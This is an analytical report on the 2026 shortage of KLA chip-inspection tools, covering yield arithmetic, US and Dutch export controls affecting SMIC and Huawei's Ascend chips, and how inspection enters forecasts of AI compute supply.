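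### Unfinished factories

Wallace also argued in January that even if the equipment industry as a whole could supply everything customers wanted at once, there would still be a limit on how fast those customers could expand. Chipmakers were short of "shells", the factory buildings that have to be ready before any tools go in, and once they had a shell, they needed every type of equipment to fill it.

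Fixing one shortage may not help much, because other equipment can still arrive late. For example, if a new factory needs ten types of equipment and each has a 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is 35%. Guaranteeing that the inspection tools arrive on time would raise that chance only to 39%.

Evidence from outside KLA supports Wallace's argument. Lam Research, which mainly makes etching and deposition tools, said that clean-room space and shortages of some components could limit equipment spending in 2027, according to EconoTimes. Late inspection tools also don't seem to have delayed many factory openings. In July Higgins said that some new factories were on schedule, and he gave this as one reason for KLA's higher forecast.

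But Wallace's argument is about opening new factories. In a factory that is already full, the lack of space makes inspection more valuable, because the factory can't make up for low yield by processing more wafers. Better yield is one of the few ways it can make more chips. Wallace said some customers were applying newer inspection technology to older processes to get more good chips from their existing factories. Futurum Research also linked this practice to the shortage of shells. High chip prices made the extra yield worth more.

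A shortage of inspection tools could have reduced the output of working chips in 2026 even though a shortage of factory space was limiting the number of wafers. Output is the number of wafers multiplied by the number of working chips per wafer, so both shortages reduce it. If a factory has space for only 30,000 wafers a month, and late deliveries of inspection tools keep its yield at 68% instead of 70%, it loses about 3% of its working chips and cannot process more wafers to make up for the loss.

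Chipmakers' own statements give little sign of a loss on that scale. TSMC reported its fast yield improvement at 2 nanometres in April 2026, while KLA was sold out, and SK Hynix said in October that its HBM4 yield was ahead of plan. Chipmakers like to report good yields, and these might have improved faster with more inspection tools. Still, a severe shortage of inspection at either company should have made it harder to meet a yield plan or beat the previous generation. A chipmaker's statement that it had inspected fewer wafers because it couldn't get tools would be much stronger evidence of harm than any toolmaker's account of its customers.

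### What the speakers stood to gain

KLA's executives want investors to believe both that customers badly need its tools and that KLA is not losing sales by delivering them late, and their statements served both purposes. In KLA's July results release, published by I-Connect007 (2026), Wallace described the company as "uniquely positioned on the critical path of AI infrastructure expansion". The critical path is a project-planning term for the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the whole project. Taken literally, the phrase is hard to reconcile with his statement in January that chipmakers would still be limited by other things even if they had unlimited equipment. He was answering an analyst who had asked what the shortage was costing KLA, so he had a reason to play it down.

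Customers' urgency is also an imperfect measure of need. A chipmaker that expects a shortage will order earlier to secure a place in the queue. When many do this, lead times grow even if factories need no more tools and the toolmaker ships as many as before. KLA benefits from early orders because it can plan production further ahead.

The sales figures are better evidence than either kind of statement. In the March and June quarters, KLA's revenue was only about 2% above the midpoint of its forecasts, even though customers were asking for more tools. One would expect this if parts supply had fixed KLA's output months earlier. Together with the jump in the second half, it makes a real shortage of KLA tools in early 2026 very likely. The figures can't show how much less chipmakers inspected as a result.

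### How factories cope

A chipmaker waiting for a new tool can try to get more use out of the ones it has. Higgins said in July that customers were running their tools at very high utilisation. But he had said in January that chipmakers keep KLA's tools busy even in downturns, because better yield is always valuable. The tools therefore probably had little idle time left to use when demand rose.

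Repairing tools faster helps a little. A factory that raises the availability of its inspection tools from 90% to 95% gains 5.6% more inspection time, the equivalent of one extra tool for every 18 it owns. Chipmakers buy service contracts partly for this reason. KLA's service revenue was $820 million in the June quarter, 17% more than a year earlier, and contracts account for 80% of it. Higgins saw an opportunity to sell more contracts to memory makers. But service revenue would have grown anyway, because the number of KLA tools in use keeps rising.

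KLA can also decide which customers get scarce tools first. Higgins said it could balance deliveries fairly well among them. Logic factories were due to take about 60% of its process-control system sales to chipmakers in the March quarter and about 73% in the September quarter. This shows how quickly the mix of customers can change, but it doesn't mean that KLA took tools away from memory makers, because total sales were growing. A chipmaker can also move a tool from an old production line to a new one, but it then inspects less on the old line.

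A factory short of inspection tools can respond most quickly by inspecting fewer lots, though outsiders can rarely see this. How much late deliveries reduce inspection depends on how many tools the factory already has. Suppose a fifth of the new tools due in a year arrive late. An established factory with 100 tools that planned to add ten has 108 instead of 110, so it can do nearly all the inspection it planned. A new factory that planned to open with 40 tools has only 32, which leaves its inspection capacity 20% below plan.

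In the earlier example of a faulty etching tool, a factory with 20% less inspection capacity would inspect about every twelfth or thirteenth lot instead of every tenth, and the average delay before the next inspected lot would rise from about 15 hours to 19. About 31 more wafers would go through the faulty tool, worth about $675,000 when finished. If ten such faults occurred each month and ruined every die on the affected wafers, the factory would lose an extra 1% of its production.

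That loss is small because this line is already running normally. If a lack of tools slows efforts to raise yield on a new process, the loss could be closer to the several percent of a year's output estimated earlier for a three-month delay in finding the first important problems. The 2026 shortage therefore posed the greatest risk to new factories, many of which also had unfinished buildings.

### Other toolmakers

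The shortage of deep ultraviolet optics probably affected packaging inspection less than the most sensitive wafer inspection. Packaging tools look for defects measured in micrometres, so they can use simpler optics. KLA's packaging tools tend to have shorter lead times than its other products, according to Higgins. Chipmakers therefore probably waited less for packaging tools from Onto Innovation and Camtek than for KLA's most sensitive wafer inspectors.

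Electron-beam tools focus the beam with magnetic and electrostatic lenses, so Applied Materials and ASML avoid some of KLA's difficulty with glass and crystal. For 2026, Applied Materials forecast process-control growth about twice as fast as the growth in KLA's total revenue. This suggests that Applied Materials could get enough parts to expand quickly, though it started from a much smaller base. More electron-beam tools would do little to relieve a shortage of broadband plasma tools, which are much faster.

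Lasertec is in a more difficult position because its actinic mask inspectors need EUV mirrors, which are even harder to make than deep ultraviolet lenses. A long delay in mirror deliveries would probably shift more mask checks to KLA's wafer inspectors.

Changing suppliers would not have solved the problem quickly. Barbarini estimates that qualifying an alternative tool takes 6 to 18 months, so a chipmaker that started looking in January 2026 could not have used one in production before July, when KLA's own supply was already improving.

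### A rising share of equipment spending

Demand for inspection tools could grow faster than the rest of the equipment market if process control takes a larger share of wafer equipment spending. In one forecast, that share rises from 7.4% in 2025 to about 9% by 2030. However, the 7.4% figure appears to be KLA's share rather than that of all process control, so the 9% probably is too.

Inspection and metrology sales would have to grow about 4% a year faster than wafer equipment spending to raise their share of it from 7.4% to 9% over five years. If wafer equipment spending rose from $120 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, for example, inspection and metrology sales on this measure would roughly double, from $8.9 billion to $18 billion. About $5.9 billion of the increase would come from market growth and $3.2 billion from the higher share.

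KLA's executives gave several reasons to expect such a rise, including that DRAM makers are using more EUV lithography, adding metal layers and giving up some of their spare circuits. A Morgan Stanley analyst said on the January call that KLA had previously told investors EUV would add about one percentage point to intensity in DRAM and HBM would add another. If DRAM accounted for a third of equipment spending, those two points would raise the overall ratio by about 0.7 points, or a little over 40% of the forecast rise.

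Wallace said intensity in logic depends on the process generation, the size of the dies and how many different designs a factory makes. Cloud companies are designing more of their own AI chips. Each design needs its own set of masks and can bring new systematic defects, so for the same number of wafers, a factory that makes 20 products needs more inspection than one that makes a single product. Higgins said the mix of designs is the main reason intensity in DRAM remains well below that in advanced logic.

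The ratio could rise without factories inspecting each wafer more. KLA could raise its prices, sell more expensive tools in the same numbers, or win business from other suppliers. Even if all process control stayed at 14% of equipment spending, KLA could go from 7.4% to 9% of that spending by raising its share of the process-control market from 53% to 64%.

The share probably didn't rise in 2026. If KLA meets its December forecast, its revenue for the year will be about 25% higher than in 2025, or about 27% higher excluding service revenue, which has been growing more slowly than tool sales. Equipment spending is on course to grow by about 29%. The parts shortage in the first half may be one reason KLA didn't grow faster than the market despite strong demand.

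KLA ran short mainly because chipmakers were buying more of every kind of equipment. Rising intensity contributed little, since it would add about 4% a year to demand for inspection tools, while the equipment market as a whole grew seven times as fast.

In October KLA forecast that the wafer equipment market would exceed $200 billion in 2027, about 29% more than in 2026. To grow at the same rate, KLA would need about $20.5 billion of revenue in 2027. Its revenue would have to grow about 3.5% a quarter from the $4.7 billion it expects in the December quarter, compared with an average of about 9% a quarter during 2026. KLA therefore looks able to keep up with a market of that size. But the forecasts have kept rising, from a consensus of around $190 billion in July, and KLA has to order optics by early 2027 for the tools it will ship that autumn.

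## Chinese AI chips made under controls on inspection tools

In 2026 most chipmakers had to wait for KLA's best inspection tools, but China's most advanced factories could not legally buy them without a US licence, which officials refuse by default. SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, makes compute dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators in such factories. Its yields are the closest thing to an experiment on how a chipmaker performs without new advanced inspection tools. The effect is hard to isolate, because SMIC also lacks EUV scanners and some of the best etching and deposition tools, and it still owns inspection tools that it bought before the controls.

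### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first targeted factories rather than specific tools. Its October 2022 rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending US equipment to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, which for logic means roughly the 16-nanometre generation and below. The rule also restricts how US companies and citizens can support production there, including through repairs. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials cannot service tools in these factories, but ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron still can.

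The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the equipment rules a year later. The US and Japanese rules of 2023 both cover tools for inspecting EUV masks, but SMIC has no EUV scanners that could use those masks.

Ordinary wafer inspection got its own entry in December 2024. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines five kinds of inspection and metrology tool by what they can do:

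| Tool | What brings it under the rule |
|---|---|
| Optical wafer inspection | Finds defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned 300 mm wafers, using light below 400 nm |
| Electron-beam wafer inspection | Finds defects of the same size, with a resolution of 1.65 nm or better, a cold field emission source, or two sources |
| Wafer-shape metrology | Stands alone and measures the wafer's shape, typically to correct the scanner in advance |
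| Focus and overlay metrology | Fits into the machine that coats and develops photoresist, switches wavelength quickly and measures overlay to better than 0.5 nm |
| Three-dimensional optical metrology | Works out the shape of structures on the wafer from optical measurements |

KLA's broadband plasma tools use light with wavelengths well below the 400-nanometre limit, and a tool that can be tuned to either side of the limit still meets this criterion. The 21-nanometre threshold is about the width of the most closely spaced wires on a 7-nanometre process, so it roughly matches the size of the smallest particle that can bridge two of them.

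The rule leaves part of the Chinese market open to these tools. BIS decided against a nationwide licence requirement because the tools also have legitimate uses in older processes. A supplier needs a licence if the factory makes advanced chips or if the buyer is on the Entity List, the US list of restricted companies, which includes SMIC and Huawei. An unlisted company that makes 28-nanometre chips can still buy sensitive inspection tools.

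BIS anticipated that some of those tools might end up in factories that make advanced chips. It tells suppliers to stop and investigate when a factory orders equipment too advanced for its stated process, or when a bridge or tunnel connects the factory to a building that makes advanced chips. A request to service a tool that someone has altered for more advanced work is another warning sign.

The US also claims authority over many foreign-made tools because they contain at least one chip made with American technology. It largely exempts shipments from allies that can impose their own controls. The Dutch government began requiring export licences for deep ultraviolet lithography equipment in September 2023 (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). It extended the requirement to some measuring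 and inspection equipment from 1 April 2025 (Government of the Netherlands, 2025). That rule uses the same 21-nanometre threshold for optical and electron-beam tools (van Gerven, *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*, 2025). ASML expected no additional effect on its business (Reuters, *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*).

ChinaTalk found no substantive change to the US equipment controls between December 2024 and mid-2026. In November 2026 BIS issued a large rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, but it mainly concerns finished chips and who may use them in overseas data centres.

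### What the reported yields imply

Public figures for SMIC's yields come from analysts and unnamed insiders, without wafer data to support them. In mid-2024 the research firm TrendForce put the yield of the Ascend 910B at 20%, although the chip had been in production for more than half a year, according to Asia Financial. Early in 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ascend yields had risen from 20% to 40% within a year. Two insiders said the next target was 60%, according to TechPowerUp. The bank Mizuho gave a lower estimate of about 30% for SMIC's yield in 2025 (Wccftech).

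Reports from 2026 are vaguer. Tom's Hardware says SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process produces substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents, but gives no percentage.

These yields sound disastrous partly because the dies are large. The 910C, which joins two 910B dies, has about 665 square millimetres of silicon in each. The Poisson model ("A compute die as large as the exposure field") converts a yield for that die into a defect density, D0, and then into a yield for the newer Ascend 950's smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres:

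| Source of the yield | Yield, 665 mm² die | Implied D0 per cm² | Yield at that D0, 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, 2024 | 20% | 0.24 | 38% |
| Mizuho, 2025 | 30% | 0.18 | 48% |
| Financial Times, early 2025 | 40% | 0.14 | 58% |
| Huawei and SMIC's reported target | 60% | 0.08 | 74% |
| TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2019 | 55% | 0.09 | 70% |

If the 40% figure is right, SMIC's defect density was only about 50% higher than TSMC's had been in 2019. Reaching the 60% target would require a lower defect density than TSMC's, so either the target is ambitious or the definition of yield is generous. Huawei may sell dies with some faulty cores switched off, in which case the true defect density is higher than the table implies. Other dies may fail because they run too slowly, not because they have a defect. Tom's Hardware includes such failures in a reported yield of about 20% for AI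 chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei.

It is also not entirely clear whose yield the Ascend figures describe. A 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia by the research group Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC-made compute dies in the 910C. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company. An average for all Ascend chips from that period could therefore include TSMC's yields as well as SMIC's.

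### Output in 2026

Output figures are even worse evidence of yield, because Huawei has been using up stockpiles. In September 2025 it planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to people cited in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That figure included dies already in inventory and relied on Huawei's own yield forecasts.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It builds the estimate from the memory available for each model:

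| Model | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total of 1.5 million units matches Huawei's own expectations as reported by the Wall Street Journal, though Epoch AI calls its own smuggling figures highly speculative. The units' combined computing power equals that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship.

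Epoch AI concludes that HBM, not compute dies, limits Huawei's output, and a rough calculation supports this. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need 2.14 million good compute dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, and about 69 of them would work at the defect density implied by Mizuho's figure. Huawei would need about 31,000 wafers a year, or 2,600 a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's 2026 capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month, which it called a conservative estimate. Even at half that yield, Huawei would need less than a tenth of SMIC's capacity.

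The calculation probably overstates the capacity SMIC has available for the 950. Phone chips and other companies' accelerators compete for the same wafers, and SMIC's total includes older lines that may not be able to run the 950's process. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report from September, describes production capacity as a constraint. According to the report, Huawei also raised the 950DT's price by 60% and blamed a tight supply of components. That explanation fits a memory shortage better than a shortage of compute dies, since the 950DT is the version that needs HBM.

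Inspection could still affect the supply of Chinese AI chips through their memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, also needs advanced inspection to raise its HBM yield, and the US rules for advanced factories apply to DRAM as well as logic. Epoch AI lists lower yields as one reason Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but most of that gap must come from the number of wafers, because even a perfect yield at CXMT could not close it.

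### Printing without EUV

SMIC's lack of EUV scanners is the main rival explanation for its low yields. The best deep ultraviolet scanners can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, centre to centre, in a single exposure, but a 7-nanometre process needs lines about 40 nanometres apart. Factories can reach this spacing with multipatterning. In one method, they print alternate lines with two separate masks. In another, they print widely spaced strips, coat the sides of each strip with a thin film and remove the strip, which leaves two narrow lines.

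Each extra pass requires more deposition, etching and cleaning, any of which can add defects. Suppose SMIC's process needs 20 more passes than TSMC's 7-nanometre process did, and each extra pass adds 0.002 killer defects per square centimetre. The defect density would rise from 0.09 to 0.13, and the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die would fall from 70% to 59%.

Patterns printed in separate passes also have to line up. If the gaps between lines should be 20 nanometres wide and the second set of lines lands 4 nanometres too far to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nanometres. The lines are more likely to short across the narrower gaps.

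Two cases help to separate the effects of multipatterning from those of inspection. TSMC reached its defect density of 0.09 on its original 7-nanometre process without EUV, so a company with experienced engineers and every inspection tool it wants can achieve good yields with multipatterning. Intel's 10-nanometre process had a similar transistor density and also relied on multipatterning, but poor yields delayed volume production from 2016 to 2019 even though Intel could buy the same inspection tools.

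SMIC's task has since become harder than either of those. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's newest process, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, which is higher than that of TSMC's original 7-nanometre process. TSMC used EUV for its own denser processes, so there is no TSMC yield to compare with SMIC's.

### What weaker inspection could cost SMIC

An inspection tool just below the US threshold would still be useful to SMIC. In a common model of particle sizes, the number of particles larger than a given size is inversely proportional to the square of that size, so a tool that detects particles down to 30 nanometres would find 44% of those larger than 20 nanometres. It would still detect a dirty chamber that sheds particles of every size, though with less certainty. But it would miss faults that produce only 20-nanometre bridges, and badly aligned multipatterning is likely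 to cause such faults.

SMIC also has more to gain from early detection than TSMC does. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If each company tried one fix per production cycle, SMIC could try three in two years and TSMC could try eight. Extra passes account for some of the eight months, and queues for scarce tools, repeated work and slow packaging may account for more.

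The possible effect on output is easy to calculate if one assumes how much of SMIC's excess defect density comes from weaker inspection. Taking 0.18 for SMIC and 0.09 for TSMC gives the following:

| Share of the excess due to weaker inspection | Yield without that handicap, 665 mm² die | Yield without that handicap, 400 mm² die | Extra good 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 49% | – |
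| A quarter | 35% | 53% | 9% |
| Half | 41% | 58% | 20% |
| All | 55% | 70% | 43% |

The last row is very unlikely to be right, because it leaves no share for extra patterning passes, missing process tools or inexperience. The first row is also hard to believe. Multipatterning depends on accurate overlay, and BIS controls overlay metrology because it helps older scanners make advanced chips. Some of the damage that people attribute to the lack of EUV may therefore come from poorer measurement, and the two causes can't be added together. A share between a tenth and a half seems plausible, but this range is a judgement.

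Data from inside SMIC could narrow the range. If the excess defects were concentrated in the layers that need multipatterning, lithography would be the more likely cause. If they were spread across all layers, and faulty tools ran for days before anyone noticed, inspection would be more likely. It would also help to know how many lots SMIC inspects, how small a defect its tools can find and how long the tools sit idle waiting for parts. The best evidence would be a comparison of two SMIC lines that run the same process with different inspection tools.

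The controls' effect on yields is hard to infer from their timing. Reported Ascend yields rose between 2024 and early 2025, by which time KLA had been unable to service advanced Chinese factories for more than two years. But yields on a new process usually rise, and these might have risen faster with KLA's help. Huawei has since changed both the die and the process, so even a reliable yield for the 950 would not be directly comparable with earlier yields.

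### Older, foreign and Chinese tools

China bought many inspection tools after the first controls. Its share of KLA's revenue rose from about 27% in the year to June 2023 to about 43% the following year, then fell to about a third. Most of these tools presumably went to factories making older chips, which could buy them legally. SMIC also had years to buy advanced tools before October 2022, and Dutch electron-beam inspectors did not need a licence under the inspection rule until April 2025. China's experience under the controls therefore shows the effects of a shortage of new tools and official repairs more than those of a complete lack of advanced inspection.

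In January 2025 KLA estimated that the December 2024 controls would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $500 million, plus or minus $100 million, or roughly 4% of its sales. This estimate doesn't show how much inspection Chinese factories went without, because they could buy some substitutes elsewhere.

Chinese suppliers of inspection and metrology tools are still small. Skyverse, of Shenzhen, makes optical tools, and when it listed its shares in 2023, its established products served 28-nanometre and older processes. Jingce, of Wuhan, started in display testing and now also sells film and line-width metrology tools and electron-beam tools to chip factories. According to market figures in Skyverse's prospectus, KLA had about 55% of Chinese inspection and metrology sales in 2020, and Skyverse had less than 2%. Skyverse has grown quickly since then, but its 2024 sales of about 1.4 billion yuan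 ($190 million) were about a twentieth of KLA's sales in China.

ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level advanced chips require, and Chinese lithography tools to be far behind. China's lag in the most sensitive optical inspection tools is probably closer to its lag in lithography, because these tools need very bright light sources and deep ultraviolet optics, which even KLA had trouble getting enough of ("The 2026 shortage of inspection tools"). Tools for metrology and for finding larger defects should be easier for Chinese companies to replace.

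### Inspection as a control point

One argument for controlling inspection tools is that few companies make them. KLA, a US company, dominates the market, so the US can restrict most of the supply without persuading another government. Inspection controls also affect factories that already have their lithography scanners. The US can't take back the deep ultraviolet machines that SMIC has installed, but it can make it harder for SMIC to find out why wafers processed on them fail.

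The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would press allies to follow the US more closely. A June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), would require an annual review of "key chokepoint" equipment. One test is whether China or another country of concern makes comparable tools in high volume. KLA's best optical inspectors would probably qualify under that test. The review would also consider components such as optics, lasers and deep ultraviolet light sources, which Chinese inspection toolmakers may need as much as scanner makers do.

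The bill mainly targets equipment other than inspection tools. Its only named nationwide ban is on deep ultraviolet lithography, after an amendment removed a type of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware. Its provisions on individual factories would affect inspection more. They cover all factories run by SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, among others, according to the sponsors' summary from Senate Democrats, and the June text would require a licence to service equipment in key factories. Inspection tools from ASML and Hitachi High-Tech would then face restrictions much like those on KLA's.

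The bill had not become law by early December. The EU's trade commissioner objected to it, and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article from People's Daily Online, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper.

Some experts think foreign tools in China's advanced factories would stop working within a year without official service. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who maintain the tools are Chinese and could work for the factories directly, and unauthorised suppliers already sell many parts. KLA's case partly supports that view, since SMIC is still making Ascend dies four years after KLA had to stop servicing China's advanced factories. However, nobody outside SMIC knows how many of its KLA tools still work properly.

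The main argument against the controls is that they give Chinese toolmakers customers. A factory that can buy from KLA has little reason to try a weaker domestic tool on valuable wafers. Once it can't, the domestic supplier gets revenue and production wafers to learn from, and the wafers may be worth more. The $500 million that KLA expected to lose in 2025 was more than twice Skyverse's total sales the year before. China was already paying to develop its own equipment before 2022, so the controls have probably sped up a programme that would have existed anyway. The effect varies by tool and should be weakest where the optics are hardest to make.

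The controls also reduce output less while Huawei has spare wafers. Poor yield makes each Ascend die more expensive, but if HBM limits the number of finished accelerators, SMIC can make up for bad dies by starting more wafers. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028. Huawei could then put more logic in each chip, and if that made SMIC's wafer output the bottleneck, yield would matter more.

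Yield will matter even more if Huawei carries out its plan to stack compute dies in Ascend chips from 2030. In Epoch AI's example, a 137-square-millimetre phone die has a 70% yield, so about half of all two-die stacks would work, before any bonding losses, if the factory didn't discard bad dies first. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a 12% yield, and only about 1% of two-die stacks would work. Huawei would also need to inspect the bonds closely. According to Epoch AI, the export controls don't cover the bond-inspection tools from KLA, Onto Innovation and Camtek, although Huawei and SMIC would still face the restrictions on listed companies.

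## Where inspection enters forecasts of AI compute

Forecasters usually estimate the future supply of AI chips from the capacity to make compute dies and HBM and to package them together. Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, all allow for yield in some way, but none lists inspection among the main limits. A shortage of inspection tools could still change their results by lowering yields or slowing the ramp of a new factory.

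### Limits in the published forecasts

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether the computing power used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold each year. It identified packaging and HBM as the main limits on chip production, which it projected would grow 30% to 100% a year. At those rates, AI developers could devote the equivalent of about 100 million H100s to training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Wafers looked plentiful, because 2 million H100s would need only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. The main text bases its projections on capacity and growth rates and gives no figure for yield.

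Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), the analysis behind AI 2027, starts from the same two limits, packaging and HBM capacity. Dean expects raw capacity for both to double each year, then divides by 1.2 because manufacturing gets harder, partly through lower yields. AI chip area therefore grows by a factor of about 1.65 a year. Better chips add another factor of 1.35, so the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million by the end of 2027.

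Yield can explain only a small part of that 1.2 discount, which compounds to a 42% reduction in output over three years. Package yield would have to fall from 95% to 55% to cause that reduction alone. Most of the discount would have to come from taller memory stacks and the work of adapting production lines, both of which Dean mentions.

Epoch AI has since built a more detailed model, which works backward from chip sales to the wafers, memory and packaging the chips used. It assumes that 50% to 85% of advanced compute dies work, with lower yields for larger dies. It also assumes that 95% to 99% of packages work when made with the older CoWoS-S method, and somewhat fewer with CoWoS-L. When a package fails, the model counts its dies and memory as lost.

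By this estimate, the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. Their share then fell to about 85% as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, while they took about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. A share close to 100% suggests a shortage but doesn't prove one, because errors in the estimates of sales and inventories could shift the figure by several percentage points. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) forecasts that the memory shortage will last through 2027 and that advanced logic will become a more serious limit.

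SemiAnalysis says its commercial model of the accelerator market combines wafer starts, packaging volumes and yields, and details of HBM supply. In March 2026, its article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described TSMC's 3-nanometre logic wafers as already one of the biggest limits on AI computing power, if not the biggest. It expected AI accelerators and their accompanying processors and networking chips to take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC couldn't add enough capacity for another two years because it had run out of cleanroom space.

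In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin accelerators needs 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV scanner about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers raise the total to about 2 million. A scanner that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt takes the yearly output of about three and a half scanners. Dylan Patel expected a shortage of cleanrooms to limit chip output in 2026 and 2027, and a shortage of EUV scanners to limit it by 2028 or 2029. His wafer counts implicitly assume a yield, and a lower yield would mean more wafers per gigawatt.

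| Forecast | Main limits on chip output | How yield enters |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Packaging and HBM | No separate figure |
| Dean, April 2025 | Packaging and HBM to 2027, then wafers | Part of a yearly discount of 1.2 |
| Chiam and colleagues, March 2026 | 3-nanometre wafers, cleanroom space and memory | Packaging yields in the commercial model |
| Patel, March 2026 | Cleanrooms, then EUV scanners | Hidden in the wafers needed per gigawatt |
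| Epoch AI, May 2026 | HBM through 2027, with logic getting tighter | 50–85% for dies, 95–99% for CoWoS-S packages |

### How the older forecasts have held up

Dean's total of 18 million H100-equivalents for 2025 was close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of that year and that about 16 million were in operation. The two definitions of an H100-equivalent differ slightly, since Dean multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation and Epoch AI counts only 8-bit operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that this choice makes no difference for most chips.

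The forecast growth rate has also been roughly accurate so far. Dean expected production in 2026 to be about 2.3 times that of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

Packaging grew slightly faster than TSMC had planned. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast used a capacity of 33,000 to 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month for the end of that year and TSMC's plan to add 60% a year through 2026, which implies about 87,000 a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI later collected industry estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 for the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of 2025, and 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026.

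Both forecasts underestimated the risk of a wafer shortage. Dean thought one "very unlikely" for three years, but the shortage that Chiam and colleagues describe arrived less than a year later. Dean also expected AI chips to use no more than about 40% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. The 86% that Chiam and colleagues expect isn't directly comparable, because it covers 3 nanometres alone and includes chips other than accelerators. Nearly every designer of AI chips moved to the same 3-nanometre process at about the same time, so wafers for that process ran short even though AI used a small share of advanced wafers overall.

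In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI also ranked electricity ahead of chips as the limit most likely to be reached first by 2030. In 2026, Chiam and colleagues argued that the main shortage had moved from packaging and power to silicon. The two claims cover different years, so it's too early to call Epoch AI's forecast wrong.

### A model with three flows

Epoch AI's formulas convert a number of chips into the components needed to make them. Solving the same formulas for the number of chips gives a simple model of output:

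Output = Y × min(D/d, H/h, S)

Here Y is the package yield, D is the number of good compute dies, H is the number of good HBM stacks, and S is the number of packages the packaging lines can assemble. The lowercase letters are the numbers of dies and stacks in each package, two and eight for a B200. Whichever of dies, stacks or packaging capacity supports the fewest packages sets the number that TSMC can start, and the package yield determines how many of those work.

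The following numbers are illustrative, though of roughly the right size for Nvidia's production in 2026:

- Established factories process 40,000 wafers a month, with 63 large dies per wafer and a yield of 67%. A new factory processes another 10,000 a month, and its yield starts at 44% and rises along the learning curve used earlier ("A compute die as large as the exposure field"). Together they make 24.4 million good dies in a year, enough for 12.2 million packages.
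- Memory makers supply 96 million good HBM stacks, enough for 12 million packages.
- Packaging lines process 60,000 wafers a month with 16 packages on each, which gives room for 11.5 million packages.
- The package yield is 95%.

Packaging is the scarcest of the three, so output is 95% of 11.5 million, or 10.9 million accelerators.

| Change | Scarcest flow | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Packaging | 10.9 million |
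| 10% more good dies through better die yield | Packaging | 10.9 million |
| Package yield of 97% | Packaging | 11.2 million |
| 10% more packaging capacity | HBM | 11.4 million |
| 10% more packaging capacity and package yield of 97% | HBM | 11.6 million |

Better die yield adds no accelerators in this case, because there isn't enough packaging capacity for the extra dies. It still saves money, since TSMC can start fewer wafers or sell the spare ones to other customers. Adding 10% to packaging capacity raises output by only 4%, because memory supply then becomes the limit.

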